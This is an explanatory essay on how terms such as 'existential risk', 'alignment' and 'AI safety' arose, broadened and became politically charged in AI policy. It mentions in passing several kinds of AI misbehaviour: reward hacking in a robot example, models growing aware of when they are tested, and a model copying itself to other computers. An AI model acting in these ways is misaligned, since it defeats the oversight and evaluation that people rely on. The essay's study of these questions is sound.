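# How contested terms have shaped the entry of AI risk into policy

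## The disputed terms and the ways a word can affect policy

Researchers, companies and governments use terms such as "existential risk", "superintelligence", "alignment", "AI safety" and "AI ethics" to discuss the harm that artificial intelligence may do. Most of these terms became common between about 2001 and 2018 in small circles of philosophers, programmers and computer scientists. They now appear in the names of government institutes, in summit declarations and in statutes. As the terms spread, people broadened their meanings, argued over them and sometimes stopped using them. Participants in AI policy often credit or blame a word for a proposal's success or failure, but it is usually hard to show whether the word affected the outcome.

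### Where the terms came from

The term "existential risk" comes from *Existential Risks*, a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) that covers much more than AI. Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they reach and whether the victims can recover. He gave the name to dangers that reach everyone and allow no recovery, which would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons does not qualify because humanity could eventually rebuild. AI is one of many dangers on his list. He imagined a badly programmed superintelligence that, told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a giant calculator. He roughly ranked the causes of sudden extinction by likelihood and put this one fourth, behind nanotechnology misuse, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation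 in which we may be living. The paper already made an argument about policy. Bostrom reasoned that nobody can learn from extinction by trial and error, so societies have to act before the evidence is in, and that markets will tend to undersupply the protection.

Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace the idea of superintelligence to the mathematician I. J. Good's "ultraintelligent machine", which would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including designing better machines. Bostrom later defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Researchers still use the word in roughly that sense, but since September 2026 the US government has also used it as a name for AI in general.

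Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, proposed the name "Friendly AI" for the remedy. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined it as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Yudkowsky had already used the name as the title of a "small subpaper" announced in September 2000, as he recalled in an April 2001 message, *“Friendly AI” appears at last!* "Friendly" described outward behavior and left open how the machine worked inside. Yudkowsky conceded that the behavior was hard to define: "Ask twenty different futurists, get twenty different answers". This term, too, came with views on policy. The book's table of contents marks "Regulation" and "Relinquishment" with minus signs and "Selective Support" with a plus.

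"Alignment" replaced "Friendly AI" around 2014, though it is uncertain who coined the term. A contributor to the LessWrong forum thread *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traced it to the phrase "the value alignment problem" in a November 2014 essay by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a notice from a Cambridge research center that Russell advised, summarized his argument as a call for researchers to rethink the goals of their work. That December, Yudkowsky's institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the word in a research agenda. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) used "aligned" to describe "a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals".

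People disagree about who coined the term "alignment". One participant in another thread, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, reported having asked Russell in person and said he denied naming the problem. Another contributor to the same thread remembered Russell suggesting the term to MIRI before anyone used it publicly. A 2002 conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter had also dealt with "value alignment", though hardly anyone cited it. Early uses also differed in scope, since MIRI's definition covered only machines smarter than people, while Russell, writing for the website Edge, recommended research on value alignment partly for the sake of domestic robots and self-driving cars.

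There is no agreement on who coined "AI safety" either. The University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe* (2025) credits Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the university, but cites no text. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, did more than any other paper to turn the label into a technical program. It remarks in passing that public discussions often used "AI safety" for the reduction of accident risk, so the phrase was already current. It defines an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". Its running example is a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because that is faster (a side effect) or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess to clean (reward hacking). The other three problems are supervising a system when checking its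 work takes a lot of time or money, letting it explore without doing damage, and keeping it reliable in surroundings unlike those of its training.

The subjects that Amodei and colleagues left out matter as much to the later disputes as those they included. They thought discussing superintelligent agents was unnecessary for their purpose and likely to become speculative. They also declared strong support for work on privacy, security and fairness, but set it aside as a different class of problem. The technical agenda of AI safety thus excluded both extinction and discrimination. Later accounts still tend to link it to extinction. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), for example, presents the 2016 paper as the step that turned Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns into a research program. Other labels were available at the time, such as "robust and beneficial",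 which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark used in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

Outsiders and insiders came to use the name "AI ethics" for a field whose founding events used the longer name "fairness, accountability, and transparency". The announcement of a 2014 NeurIPS workshop, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, expressed concern about machine learning's growing role in employment, healthcare, education and policing. One of its questions was how a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) can stay accurate without discriminating. By February 2018 the workshop had grown into a conference at New York University's law school. The conference, now called ACM FAccT, said in a press release that it expected more than 450 attendees from computer science, law and the social sciences, and described its subject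 as "algorithmic systems". Neither the announcement nor the press release mentions extinction or superintelligence.

### Contested terms and politicized terms

A term is contested when its users agree that it matters but disagree about what it covers. The standard philosophical treatment, Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), is stricter. Gallie imagined a bowling championship with no scores and no judges. One team relies on speed, another on direction, another on swerve, and each team's supporters call it "the champions" while trying to convert everyone else, both to the team and to their own standard of good bowling. For Gallie, an essentially contested concept must express approval of some achievement. The achievement must have several parts, which people can reasonably rank in different orders, and new circumstances must be able to change what counts as achieving it. Each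 side must also know that others contest its use of the word and have some appreciation of the others' criteria.

"AI safety" meets most of these conditions easily. Hardly anyone favors unsafe AI, people rank its many harms differently, and new systems keep adding more. The difficulty is an objection that Gallie raised and tried to answer. The teams may be playing different games, with a shared name hiding the difference. Gallie replied that the teams share a dispute only if their styles all descend from a common model whose authority they all accept.

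In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) believe that safety researchers have a simple idea of AI safety as research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. Many researchers would endorse that definition if asked. Yet people in the field often treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal, and catastrophes caused by future systems as the core. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe this as a gap between the concept people think they are using and the one that determines how they apply the term. They argue for closing the gap by accepting the wider meaning. Someone who sees two fields with different methods and worries could reply that such a general definition would unite them only in name. In either case, the boundary has practical consequences because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, it affects who counts as an expert and whom officials invite to speak.

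"Alignment" is also contested, because definitions differ on whether an aligned system must have beneficial goals. MIRI's 2014 definition required them. Burden and colleagues call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. On their definition, a system could be perfectly aligned with a dictator.

A term is politicized when using it signals a side, which can happen even if its meaning is undisputed. "Estate tax" and "death tax" refer to the same American levy, and nobody disputes what they cover, but a speaker who says "death tax" almost certainly opposes it. The sides need not be political parties. In the essay *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a founding research director of the UK government's AI safety institute recalls a researcher who said "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety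 stuff", and adds that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. Disputes over a term's meaning can make it easier to politicize. The director also writes that early work on racial and gender bias in language models helped the Trump administration and technology interests tie all of "AI safety" to "wokeness".

### Four ways a word can affect policy

A word can draw attention to a problem. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had a striking title, received wide press coverage and won praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Burden and colleagues write that this publicity "may have contributed" to the growth in research and funding that followed. Their caution is justified because neural networks had been advancing rapidly since 2012, and a funder who became worried in 2015 could have been reacting to that progress rather than to the book, let alone its title.

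A word can also hold a coalition together if it is broad enough to cover the members' different aims. The former research director's essay describes the adoption of "AI safety" around 2015 as an effort to make work on extinction risk respectable by grouping it with tasks such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. In the essay's account, the effort partly succeeded but had a drawback, since the institute's other research director accepted the label "AI safety researcher" but not "AI existential safety researcher". This is one participant's interpretation. Amodei and colleagues gave a different reason for their practical framing, saying that extreme scenarios led to imprecise discussion.

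A term can also affect which agency or budget a problem falls under. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as a system's avoidance of *unintended* harm. If a government adopted that definition, a chatbot that reveals medical records because of a design flaw would be a safety problem, and could go to a standards body or a consumer regulator. If a hostile intelligence service extracted the same records, that would be a security problem, and the officials, money and secrecy rules would be different. But the definition separates these cases only if people use it consistently. The same paper observes that influential international reports use "safety" for the full spectrum of risks from advanced AI, and responsibility for a problem cannot be inferred from the word when it is used that broadly.

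Finally, a word can become a legal test. The EU's AI Act does this with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Developers whose models meet the act's criteria take on extra duties. Once a term has this legal role, lawyers argue over the criteria, and how the phrase sounds to voters hardly matters.

### The problem of proof

A single defeat cannot show whether a bill's name contributed to it. Suppose a legislature votes down an "AI Safety Act" that would have required developers to test their largest models before release. Its supporters may blame the name, but some members may have disliked the testing requirement under any name, companies may have lobbied well, or the bill may have reached the floor in the week of a budget crisis. Studying more defeats does not solve this problem, because sponsors choose names with the outcome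 in mind. If they save their mildest titles for the bills they expect to struggle, mildly titled bills will fail more often, and a careless observer will conclude that mild titles make bills fail.

Wording experiments can show whether a word changes people's answers, but it is less clear what they show about policy. Researchers give randomly chosen groups the same question or message in different words, so a difference in answers larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the wording. But the respondents are not committee chairs, they may spend only two minutes on the survey, and they hear no reply from opponents. A new word may also suggest a different policy. Someone who reads "AI security" in place of "AI safety" may picture more attention to hackers and less to bias, in which case the experiment measures a reaction to that imagined content.

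Near-identical bills with different names offer evidence closer to real decisions. The best comparison would be between two bills with the same operative text, similar sponsors and different titles, introduced in the same chamber and session, but such pairs are rare. Bills in different states face different majorities and lobbies, and bills introduced a year apart are debated amid different news. Still, if the same text fails under several names, the name is a poor explanation for the failure.

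The remaining kind of evidence is a renaming that leaves the work unchanged. If an institute keeps its mandate, staff and budget while its political support rises or falls, the new name is a plausible cause. Such cases are rare even inside the field. The Singularity Institute became MIRI in 2012, the year deep learning took off. It had also switched from trying to build advanced AI to trying to make it safe, though Burden and colleagues cannot date the change. The fairness conference dropped the name FAT* immediately after its 2020 meeting, and the 2021 meeting took place online, so attendance figures would mix the effect of the name with that of the pandemic.

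The motives for a renaming are no easier to infer than its effects. MIRI's 2014 agenda was titled "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". In 2016 MIRI announced a new title, "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests". MIRI said it needed to distinguish this agenda from a second one, though an outsider might guess that it wanted to drop the lurid word "superintelligence".

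A word's effect on policy is easier to prove for some of the four routes than for others. When a legislature changes a statutory definition, anyone can check which companies it now covers. When responsibility moves between agencies, the change appears in mandates and budget lines, though officials may have already decided on it for other reasons. Effects on attention and coalitions are the hardest to prove because nobody can observe which grants or allies the same cause would have attracted under another name.

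## How "safety" and "alignment" came to cover more and more

A term that holds a coalition together has to be broad enough for all its members. Both "AI safety" and "alignment" have become much broader since about 2015. People broadened "safety" partly on purpose, first to make worries about extinction respectable and later to include harms that AI was already causing. "Alignment" broadened mainly because methods developed under that name proved useful for making products.

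### Concept creep

In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam described how concepts of harm expand horizontally, when people apply them to new kinds of cases, and vertically, when people apply them to milder ones. His examples were abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (2021), by Haslam and two colleagues, follows "bullying" from the 1970s, when it meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against those with less power. The word expanded horizontally to include adults in workplaces, shunning and online behavior, and vertically to include acts that were unintentional, happened once or targeted someone of equal or higher power.

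Psychologists mostly think concept creep has both benefits and harms. A wider concept can help people recognize mistreatment they used to overlook, but it can also lead them to treat everyday unpleasantness as pathology and make grave cases seem trivial. Psychologists have proposed several causes, including a growing sensitivity to risk and new phenomena that need a name. Political actors may also stretch a concept on purpose to make an issue look more serious.

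*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) applies the idea to AI. The paper's starting point for measuring the expansion is safety science, the engineering discipline behind international standards for electronic equipment and cars. On its dominant definition, a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Engineers can rarely reduce it to zero, so somebody has to judge how much is acceptable, and the answer differs between industries. The harms are mostly direct and physical, such as burns, broken bones, wrecked equipment and pollution, but severe psychological injury also counts, as does overloading a pilot with a crowded cockpit display. A hiring program that discriminates against women would be at most a marginal concern.

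Fearnley and Habli find that "safety" has since expanded to include systemic injustice, existential risk and emotional wellbeing. They class the first two as horizontal creep. They cite the UK's AI Safety Institute, which listed systemic discrimination and effects on democracy as relevant to safety, and the European Network for AI Safety, which defined its subject as protecting humanity from "uncontrollable AI scenarios". Emotional wellbeing is their example of vertical creep. Safety engineers used to worry about trauma and burnout, but researchers now propose safety tests for chatbots that cover mental health and offensive language.

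The finding depends heavily on the starting point. Someone who started from Yudkowsky's circle in 2001 would find extinction at the center and biased hiring added later. Fearnley and Habli rely on quotations and do not count how usage changed over time, and they acknowledge that they are partly comparing general safety with AI safety. It is also debatable whether extinction is a new kind of harm, since it would be the largest possible harm to human health. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create meaning.

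One explanation for why "safety" and "alignment" came to cover more is that AI systems adapt, converse and reach millions of people, and so cause harms that older machinery could not. This accounts well for the inclusion of emotional dependence on chatbots but poorly for that of existential risk, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about existential risk two decades before such systems existed.

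Fearnley and Habli see two benefits in the wider concept. It encourages engineers to examine the people and institutions around a system as well as its code, and to notice how different risks interact. It could also improve safety cases, a practice the UK nuclear industry developed more than sixty years ago, in which a structured argument, backed by evidence, shows that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. When "safe" can mean many things, a developer has to specify which harms the argument covers and for whom it has reduced them. That precision depends on someone demanding it, as a regulator can when reviewing a safety case. The signatories of a summit declaration have good reason to leave the word vague.

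Broadening these terms has overloaded them and caused disputes. In November 2023, governments issued the Bletchley Declaration at the UK's AI Safety Summit. John Tasioulas, who directs an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, complained that it stretched safety beyond catastrophe and threats to life to "pretty much all values under the sun", including human rights and the UN's development goals. The term "existential risk" also causes friction, because many people associate it with effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good by evidence and reasoning, which funded much early AI safety work. Some researchers who want to make AI safe do not want that association. Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the broadening is good or bad overall, but they warn that if everything is a safety issue, the concept may become "operationally meaningless".

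### Two deliberate broadenings

The first broadening came around 2015, and David Krueger, the UK institute's former research director, describes it as a bid for respectability. People worried about extinction distinguished "short-term" from "long-term" safety. They grouped fairness research with work on self-driving cars as short-term, although the two fields were almost entirely separate. Krueger disliked the labels because they implied any existential risk was far off.

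*Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger's series of recollections, takes its title from a mostly disparaging word for people who warn of AI catastrophe. In it, Krueger describes the field's attitude toward AI safety as a research topic moving from ignorance to hostility to grudging respect. That sequence fits the idea that the broader label helped. But in the same years, Amodei and colleagues published problems that ordinary machine-learning researchers could work on, and AI was improving fast, so researchers may have come to respect the problems regardless of what the topic was called.

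In 2023, people concerned with present harms broadened "safety" a second time. By that summer the British government had put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models and was planning its summit. In July the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published an editorial in *Science*, *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They called the field's technical agenda inadequate and argued that safety must also cover risks to human rights, social justice and democracy. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, asked the government that year for an "expansive" definition. Fearnley and Habli report that the institute's own list of harms ran from accidents and misuse to the erosion of democratic institutions and poor working conditions in the AI supply chain.

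The US government took up the wider meaning on November 1, the first day of the summit. *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), a speech given in London, begins with cyberattacks and biological weapons, the dangers that people "often" called existential. Harris then applied the word to harms to individuals. If a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and about a young father whom biased facial recognition sends to prison. She concluded that "to define AI safety", governments had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". She also announced the US AI Safety Institute. The redefinition was planned, as a White House official listed "Defining AI Safety" among the speech's goals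 in a press pool report kept by the American Presidency Project (2023).

Nelson later denied that anyone had broadened the term. In March 2024 she told the journalist Reed Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, that foundational work on AI safety had "always included a broad definition", and that the UK had tried to narrow it to technical questions about future systems. This is hard to accept because her own editorial described AI safety as a "young research program" in which companies were investing even as they cut the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with current harms, which implies that the two were separate. Amodei and colleagues had likewise set fairness aside in 2016. Nelson is right that technology companies used the word "safety" for work on harms such as harassment and fraud long before 2023, but AI safety researchers used it for different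 work. The British definition was also broader than she suggested, since the institute referred to discrimination and democracy.

### How "alignment" came to mean product behavior

In its early use, "AI alignment" concerned very capable future systems. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) call this meaning "takeover avoidance" in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. According to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, the researcher Paul Christiano still preferred "AI control" in 2016 but then renamed his blog to use "alignment". A newsletter and an online forum adopted the term in 2018, and Wikipedia's editors followed in 2020.

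Language models then gave the word "alignment" a commercial use. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger explains this change using GPT-3, OpenAI's precursor to ChatGPT. GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next piece of text, so it did not follow instructions. A user who wanted the French for "apple" could type a list of fruits with their translations and leave the last one blank, and GPT-3 would probably fill in "pomme". It was able to translate but was not inclined to do so on request. Alignment techniques changed that, which made the model usable by anyone. Krueger recalls that problems other researchers had dismissed as nonsense became central to AI almost overnight.

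In its older sense, alignment concerned what a system is trying to do. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, used the term more broadly, describing language models that gave untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers as "not aligned with their users". A model can give a false answer because it does not know the true one, so under the newer usage, which Jha and colleagues call "task reliability", ignorance is a form of misalignment.

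*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes a change in training methods from instruction following, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, to preference optimization, in which it learns from judgments about which of several answers is better. The second method improved everyday behavior but reduced complicated values to a single score for a single reply. "Alignment" now covers so much that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides it into "preference alignment", which includes tone, "value alignment", which concerns broad ethics, and "safety alignment", which means refusing malicious requests and resisting attempts to get around the refusal. Safety has become a kind of alignment, although researchers had adopted "alignment" because "safety" was too broad.

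Governments can use alignment techniques to enforce rules on content. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, point out that a method for withholding bomb-making instructions works just as well for withholding history. China's 2023 rules require AI output to reflect "socialist core values". Its internet regulator reportedly makes companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of the refusals concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann also cite Elon Musk's changes to his company's chatbot, Grok, after it gave answers he disagreed with, and the Trump administration's pressure on companies to remove instructions about diversity. They support alignment research but object that its standard definition, making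 AI act on "human intentions and values", does not specify whose intentions and values.

Using one word for several aims matters only if the aims conflict, and Jha and colleagues argue that they sometimes do. They add a third aim, "social judiciousness", under which a system is misaligned if its use creates or worsens harmful social trends. A recommendation system that maximizes clicks and leaves people addicted succeeds at task reliability but fails at social judiciousness. Reducing hallucinations (a model's confident falsehoods) helps people worried about misinformation, but someone worried about an AI takeover may object that it makes the model more competent, and perhaps more aware of when humans are testing it. Nobody has yet shown how often such conflicts occur, and Jha and colleagues propose this as a question for experiments. They also accept that some measures, such as filtering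 training data, can serve several aims at once.

This ambiguity is already present in legislation. The EU's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" and to evaluating models with appropriate tools, but, as Jha and colleagues note, it does not distinguish between the aims. An auditor could check a model for demographic bias when the concern was that it might copy itself to other computers, or the reverse.

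Krueger objects that the confusions all make the situation look better than it is. A company that calls its model aligned may mean only that the model seems well behaved, which leaves open whether anyone could tell if it were not. Even a fully aligned model might serve a profit-seeking company or the organizers of a coup. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the related argument that individually safe systems can still damage institutions when millions of people use them. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) raises a safety-engineering objection to equating safety with meeting the designers' intent, because a machine can do exactly what they intended and still hurt people.

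### New names, and the charge of safetywashing

People concerned with extinction tried to recover a precise term. "AI existential safety", which Burden and colleagues define as preventing AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction or worse, came into use partly to reverse the dilution of "AI safety". Yudkowsky promoted a blunter name, "AI notkilleveryoneism", which clearly excluded issues such as fair lending. It did not catch on, and by April 2023 the LessWrong forum had a post titled "'notkilleveryoneism' sounds dumb". In the forum post *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, a researcher who preferred "alignment" to "safety" remarked that "alignment" too was sliding on "the semantic treadmill" and might soon need replacing.

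Any new name would probably broaden in the same way, because a term becomes common when newcomers find it useful, and they use it for their own purposes. A term too odd or alarming for newcomers would keep its meaning, but ministers would not use it to name an institute.

Broad terms also invite misuse. *Safetywashing*, a 2022 LessWrong essay, took its title from "greenwashing", the practice of advertising a company as greener than it is. It cited a butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron reportedly spent little to maintain and millions to advertise. Its AI example was a start-up that was training models to operate software tools and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". A commenter recalled hearing the term often in AI ethics circles in 2018, so people in both AI safety and AI ethics had suspected companies of borrowing their language.

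*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) made the accusation measurable. Models that do well on one benchmark, or standard test, tend to do well on others, which suggests that many benchmarks measure the same general capability. Ren and colleagues statistically extracted this common component and checked whether tests promoted as safety tests measure anything else. If a safety score simply rises with general capability, a company can present an ordinary improvement in its model as progress on safety.

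### The dispute over the definition

Yudkowsky wants separate names for separate problems. He told Albergotti that "having AIs not kill everyone" and having banks' AIs "make fair loans" are different projects, and that it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk, gave similar advice, saying that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes. Albergotti added that nobody expects the US agency responsible for protecting workers from physical harm to also cut carbon emissions or retrain workers who lose their jobs.

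Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who favor the wide meaning, draw the opposite conclusion. Their definition would cover bias, surveillance and economic harm as well as terrorism and autonomous weapons. They think funders and officials would then judge each project on its merits, without first asking which field it belongs to. They also reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, and therefore reject the baseline Fearnley and Habli use to measure creep.

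The broad definition is more persuasive for deciding whom to invite to a hearing than for deciding what to research. There is no obvious reason to exclude someone who studies wrongful arrests from a hearing on AI harms. But judging research projects requires some way to compare them, and a common name does not provide one. If Jha and colleagues are right that a remedy for one harm can aggravate another, officials will need to distinguish between kinds of harm anyway. Yudkowsky's proposal has a different weakness, because people can use separate names as a reason to ignore problems that overlap. Deceptive chatbots, for example, concern both consumer regulators and people who fear that AI will escape control.

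Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, would drop the word "safety" and use "responsible AI" instead, which would put the duty on the people who build and use applications. In *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"* (2025), Ng argues that AI resembles a laptop, which is neither safe nor unsafe until somebody uses it for something. He concedes that an airplane is different, because a badly built one is dangerous even with a skilled pilot. Deepfake pornography fits the laptop comparison, since the harm lies in the use. A model that pursues goals its developers never intended would have a fault in its construction, like the badly built airplane. Ng's term therefore assumes that the laptop is the right comparison, which is his main disagreement with people who fear loss of control.

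Other critics think that talk of safety narrows politics, however broadly people define the term. Two weeks after Harris's speech, Brian Chen, policy director of the research organization Data & Society, called her combination of present and future harms "smart politics" but advised people concerned with present harms to resist it (*The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, 2023). Chen relied on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of US civil rights policy. To protect Black Americans from mobs, the Truman administration defined a "right to safety" as freedom from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this made "lawful" violence more legitimate, and that reformers who had wanted to end the violence ended up modernizing police procedures. Chen expected "safe AI" to lead similarly to audits and reporting requirements while surveillance and the decline of workers' power continued. The parallel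 shows how a word could limit demands, but not that activists would have won more under another one. Audits are also a common outcome of technology regulation, whatever it is called.

In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) is more hopeful about the ambiguity, calling safety a "boundary object" that groups can work on together while understanding it differently. The White House blueprint treated discrimination as a safety matter, whereas SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, dealt with mass casualties and huge financial damage. A model could satisfy either and fail the other. Wang considers the disagreement useful because it keeps open the question "safety for whom?" But an agency with a fixed budget has to set priorities, and using the same word for different concerns can only postpone that decision.

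### Whether breadth won allies and later provoked attacks

A common account holds that the broad meaning of "safety" brought allies in 2023 and later made the term easy to attack as censorship. Some evidence supports the first half. In mid-November 2023, Stanford hosted a meeting, which Lazar helped organize, between AI safety researchers and researchers on fairness and accountability. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) records the discussions. President Biden's executive order of October 30, titled "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy", combined rules for the most advanced models with measures on housing, work and education. Chen reports that many groups applauded the measures on housing, work and education.

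But those groups may have applauded the measures and cared little about the title. Harris also announced that ten philanthropies had pledged $200 million, for causes that already had supporters, such as workers' rights and preventing discrimination. The British government had funded its taskforce before most of the campaign to widen the definition took place. The broad term brought people together and helped put several agendas into the same executive order. None of this shows that anyone came to support testing advanced models for catastrophic risks because the tests shared a name with civil rights protections.

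People predicted the second half of the account, which counts in its favor. In March 2024 someone who had attended a meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee told Albergotti of a worry that "AI safety", by including content moderation, would become synonymous with what conservatives call "woke AI". In the same article Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, accused people "obsessed with the DEI stuff" of deliberately confusing diversity in generated images with threats to civilization. So the broad meaning gave critics an argument, and they were using it before the change of administration in 2025.

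Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as Black, and critics would have objected whether Google called the policy behind it safety, responsibility or trust. Solana was already a frequent critic of content moderation at large technology companies. The evidence that Ball and Hackemann collect on "alignment" also suggests that critics object to more than the word, since the pair's charge of censorship rests on what companies and governments make models refuse to discuss.

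A narrow definition would also have had opponents. When Vice President Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, Ng welcomed the change of focus. Ng objected to the time the Bletchley summit had spent on "science-fiction AI fears", the same subject that Yudkowsky wanted to give its own name.

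## How the vocabulary of AI risk became a mark of political camps

When Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, he also signaled to Republicans that the phrase belonged to the other side. This was a party cue, a signal from a leader about which side a word or policy belongs to. The leader links the word to a group that supporters already dislike, and they remember the link, though most of them have never read a paper on AI. From then on, anyone on that side who uses the word draws suspicion. A Republican state senator may still want developers to test their models, but if she calls her proposal an "AI safety" bill, she will have to keep explaining that she does not belong to the disliked group.

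In experiments published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen told American students which party supported a welfare proposal, then asked them to judge it. Liberals approved of a harsh plan if they believed Democrats backed it, conservatives approved of a generous one if they believed Republicans did, and both groups insisted they had decided on the merits. The students knew only what Cohen told them about the plan, whereas voters know more about AI because they use chatbots and see data centers going up near their homes, so experience as well as party cues can influence their views.

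### Labels before the parties took sides

Before "doomer" became a word for people who fear AI, it was internet slang for someone convinced that civilization was finished. The newer sense spread in 2023, after ChatGPT's success brought warnings of extinction into the newspapers. A rival camp in Silicon Valley wanted AI to advance as fast as possible. It called itself "e/acc", for "effective accelerationism", a play on "effective altruism", and called its opponents "decels", short for "decelerationists". These labels marked a division within the technology industry, but not yet one between Republicans and Democrats. Elon Musk, for instance, was already a prominent critic of the left when he signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a pause in AI development.

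The word "doomer" covers both people who think extinction is nearly certain and people who put the chance at 5 percent and want companies to run more tests. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* complained that talk of a single "AI doomer movement" mainly helps critics stay on their "high horse". Others have adopted the word with some irony, as Krueger did in the title of his recollections.

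Critics on the left had their own label, "TESCREAL", which the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined in 2023. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, spells it out as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Several of these are hopes of remaking humanity through technology, and longtermism is the view that protecting future generations should be a top priority. The acronym groups them all as one tradition with shared assumptions, so it covers both people who want superintelligence soon and people who are terrified of it. A reader who accepts the label has a reason to distrust the phrase "existential risk" before hearing any argument about AI.

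By mid-2024 the dispute had reached the term "AI safety". In June, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* compared the phrase to "election integrity", which everyone claims to support but each side understands differently. It reported that Musk was leading an effort to make "AI safety" mean removing the limits that keep chatbots from making racist or antisemitic remarks. He argued that AI "should not be taught to lie", even when the truth is politically incorrect. On that view, a model trained to avoid giving offense is unsafe. Conservatives who argued this way were still trying to define the phrase on their own terms, which suggests that they thought it was valuable.

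### The White House takes a side

In Paris in February 2025, Vance gave up that competition. He warned that when a large established company seeks safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He also promised to keep American AI free of ideological bias and censorship. The speech thus combined two complaints about safety rules: that they protect big companies and that they restrict speech.

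The executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which Trump signed in July 2025, acted on the complaint about speech. It required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to exclude. It did not forbid safety testing, and the administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, called for research on controlling AI systems and for tests of the most advanced models for national-security risks. At this stage the administration was rejecting the vocabulary of AI safety while keeping some of the policies. Other governments were also using the word "safety" less. Kraus (2025) pointed out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the word did not appear in the statement on AI that the G7 countries issued that summer.

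In October 2025 the criticism turned to the motives of safety advocates. Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had separately suggested that some advocates were serving their own interests or those of billionaires behind the scenes. Safety groups told Zeff that this was an attempt to intimidate them.

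Conservatives who wanted rules for AI used other words. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) described a coalition, the Alliance for a Better Future, that used the terms "pro-innovation" and "pro-family advocacy" for itself and asked for "common-sense" guardrails. Littlejohn, in *Fighting for a Better Future*, presented the coalition's aims as human flourishing, stronger families and human agency in the face of "our new artificial overlords". AI safety researchers would recognize the fear of losing control, though the language comes from social conservatism. The coalition may have chosen its words tactically, but people who worry more about children than about rogue software would use them anyway.

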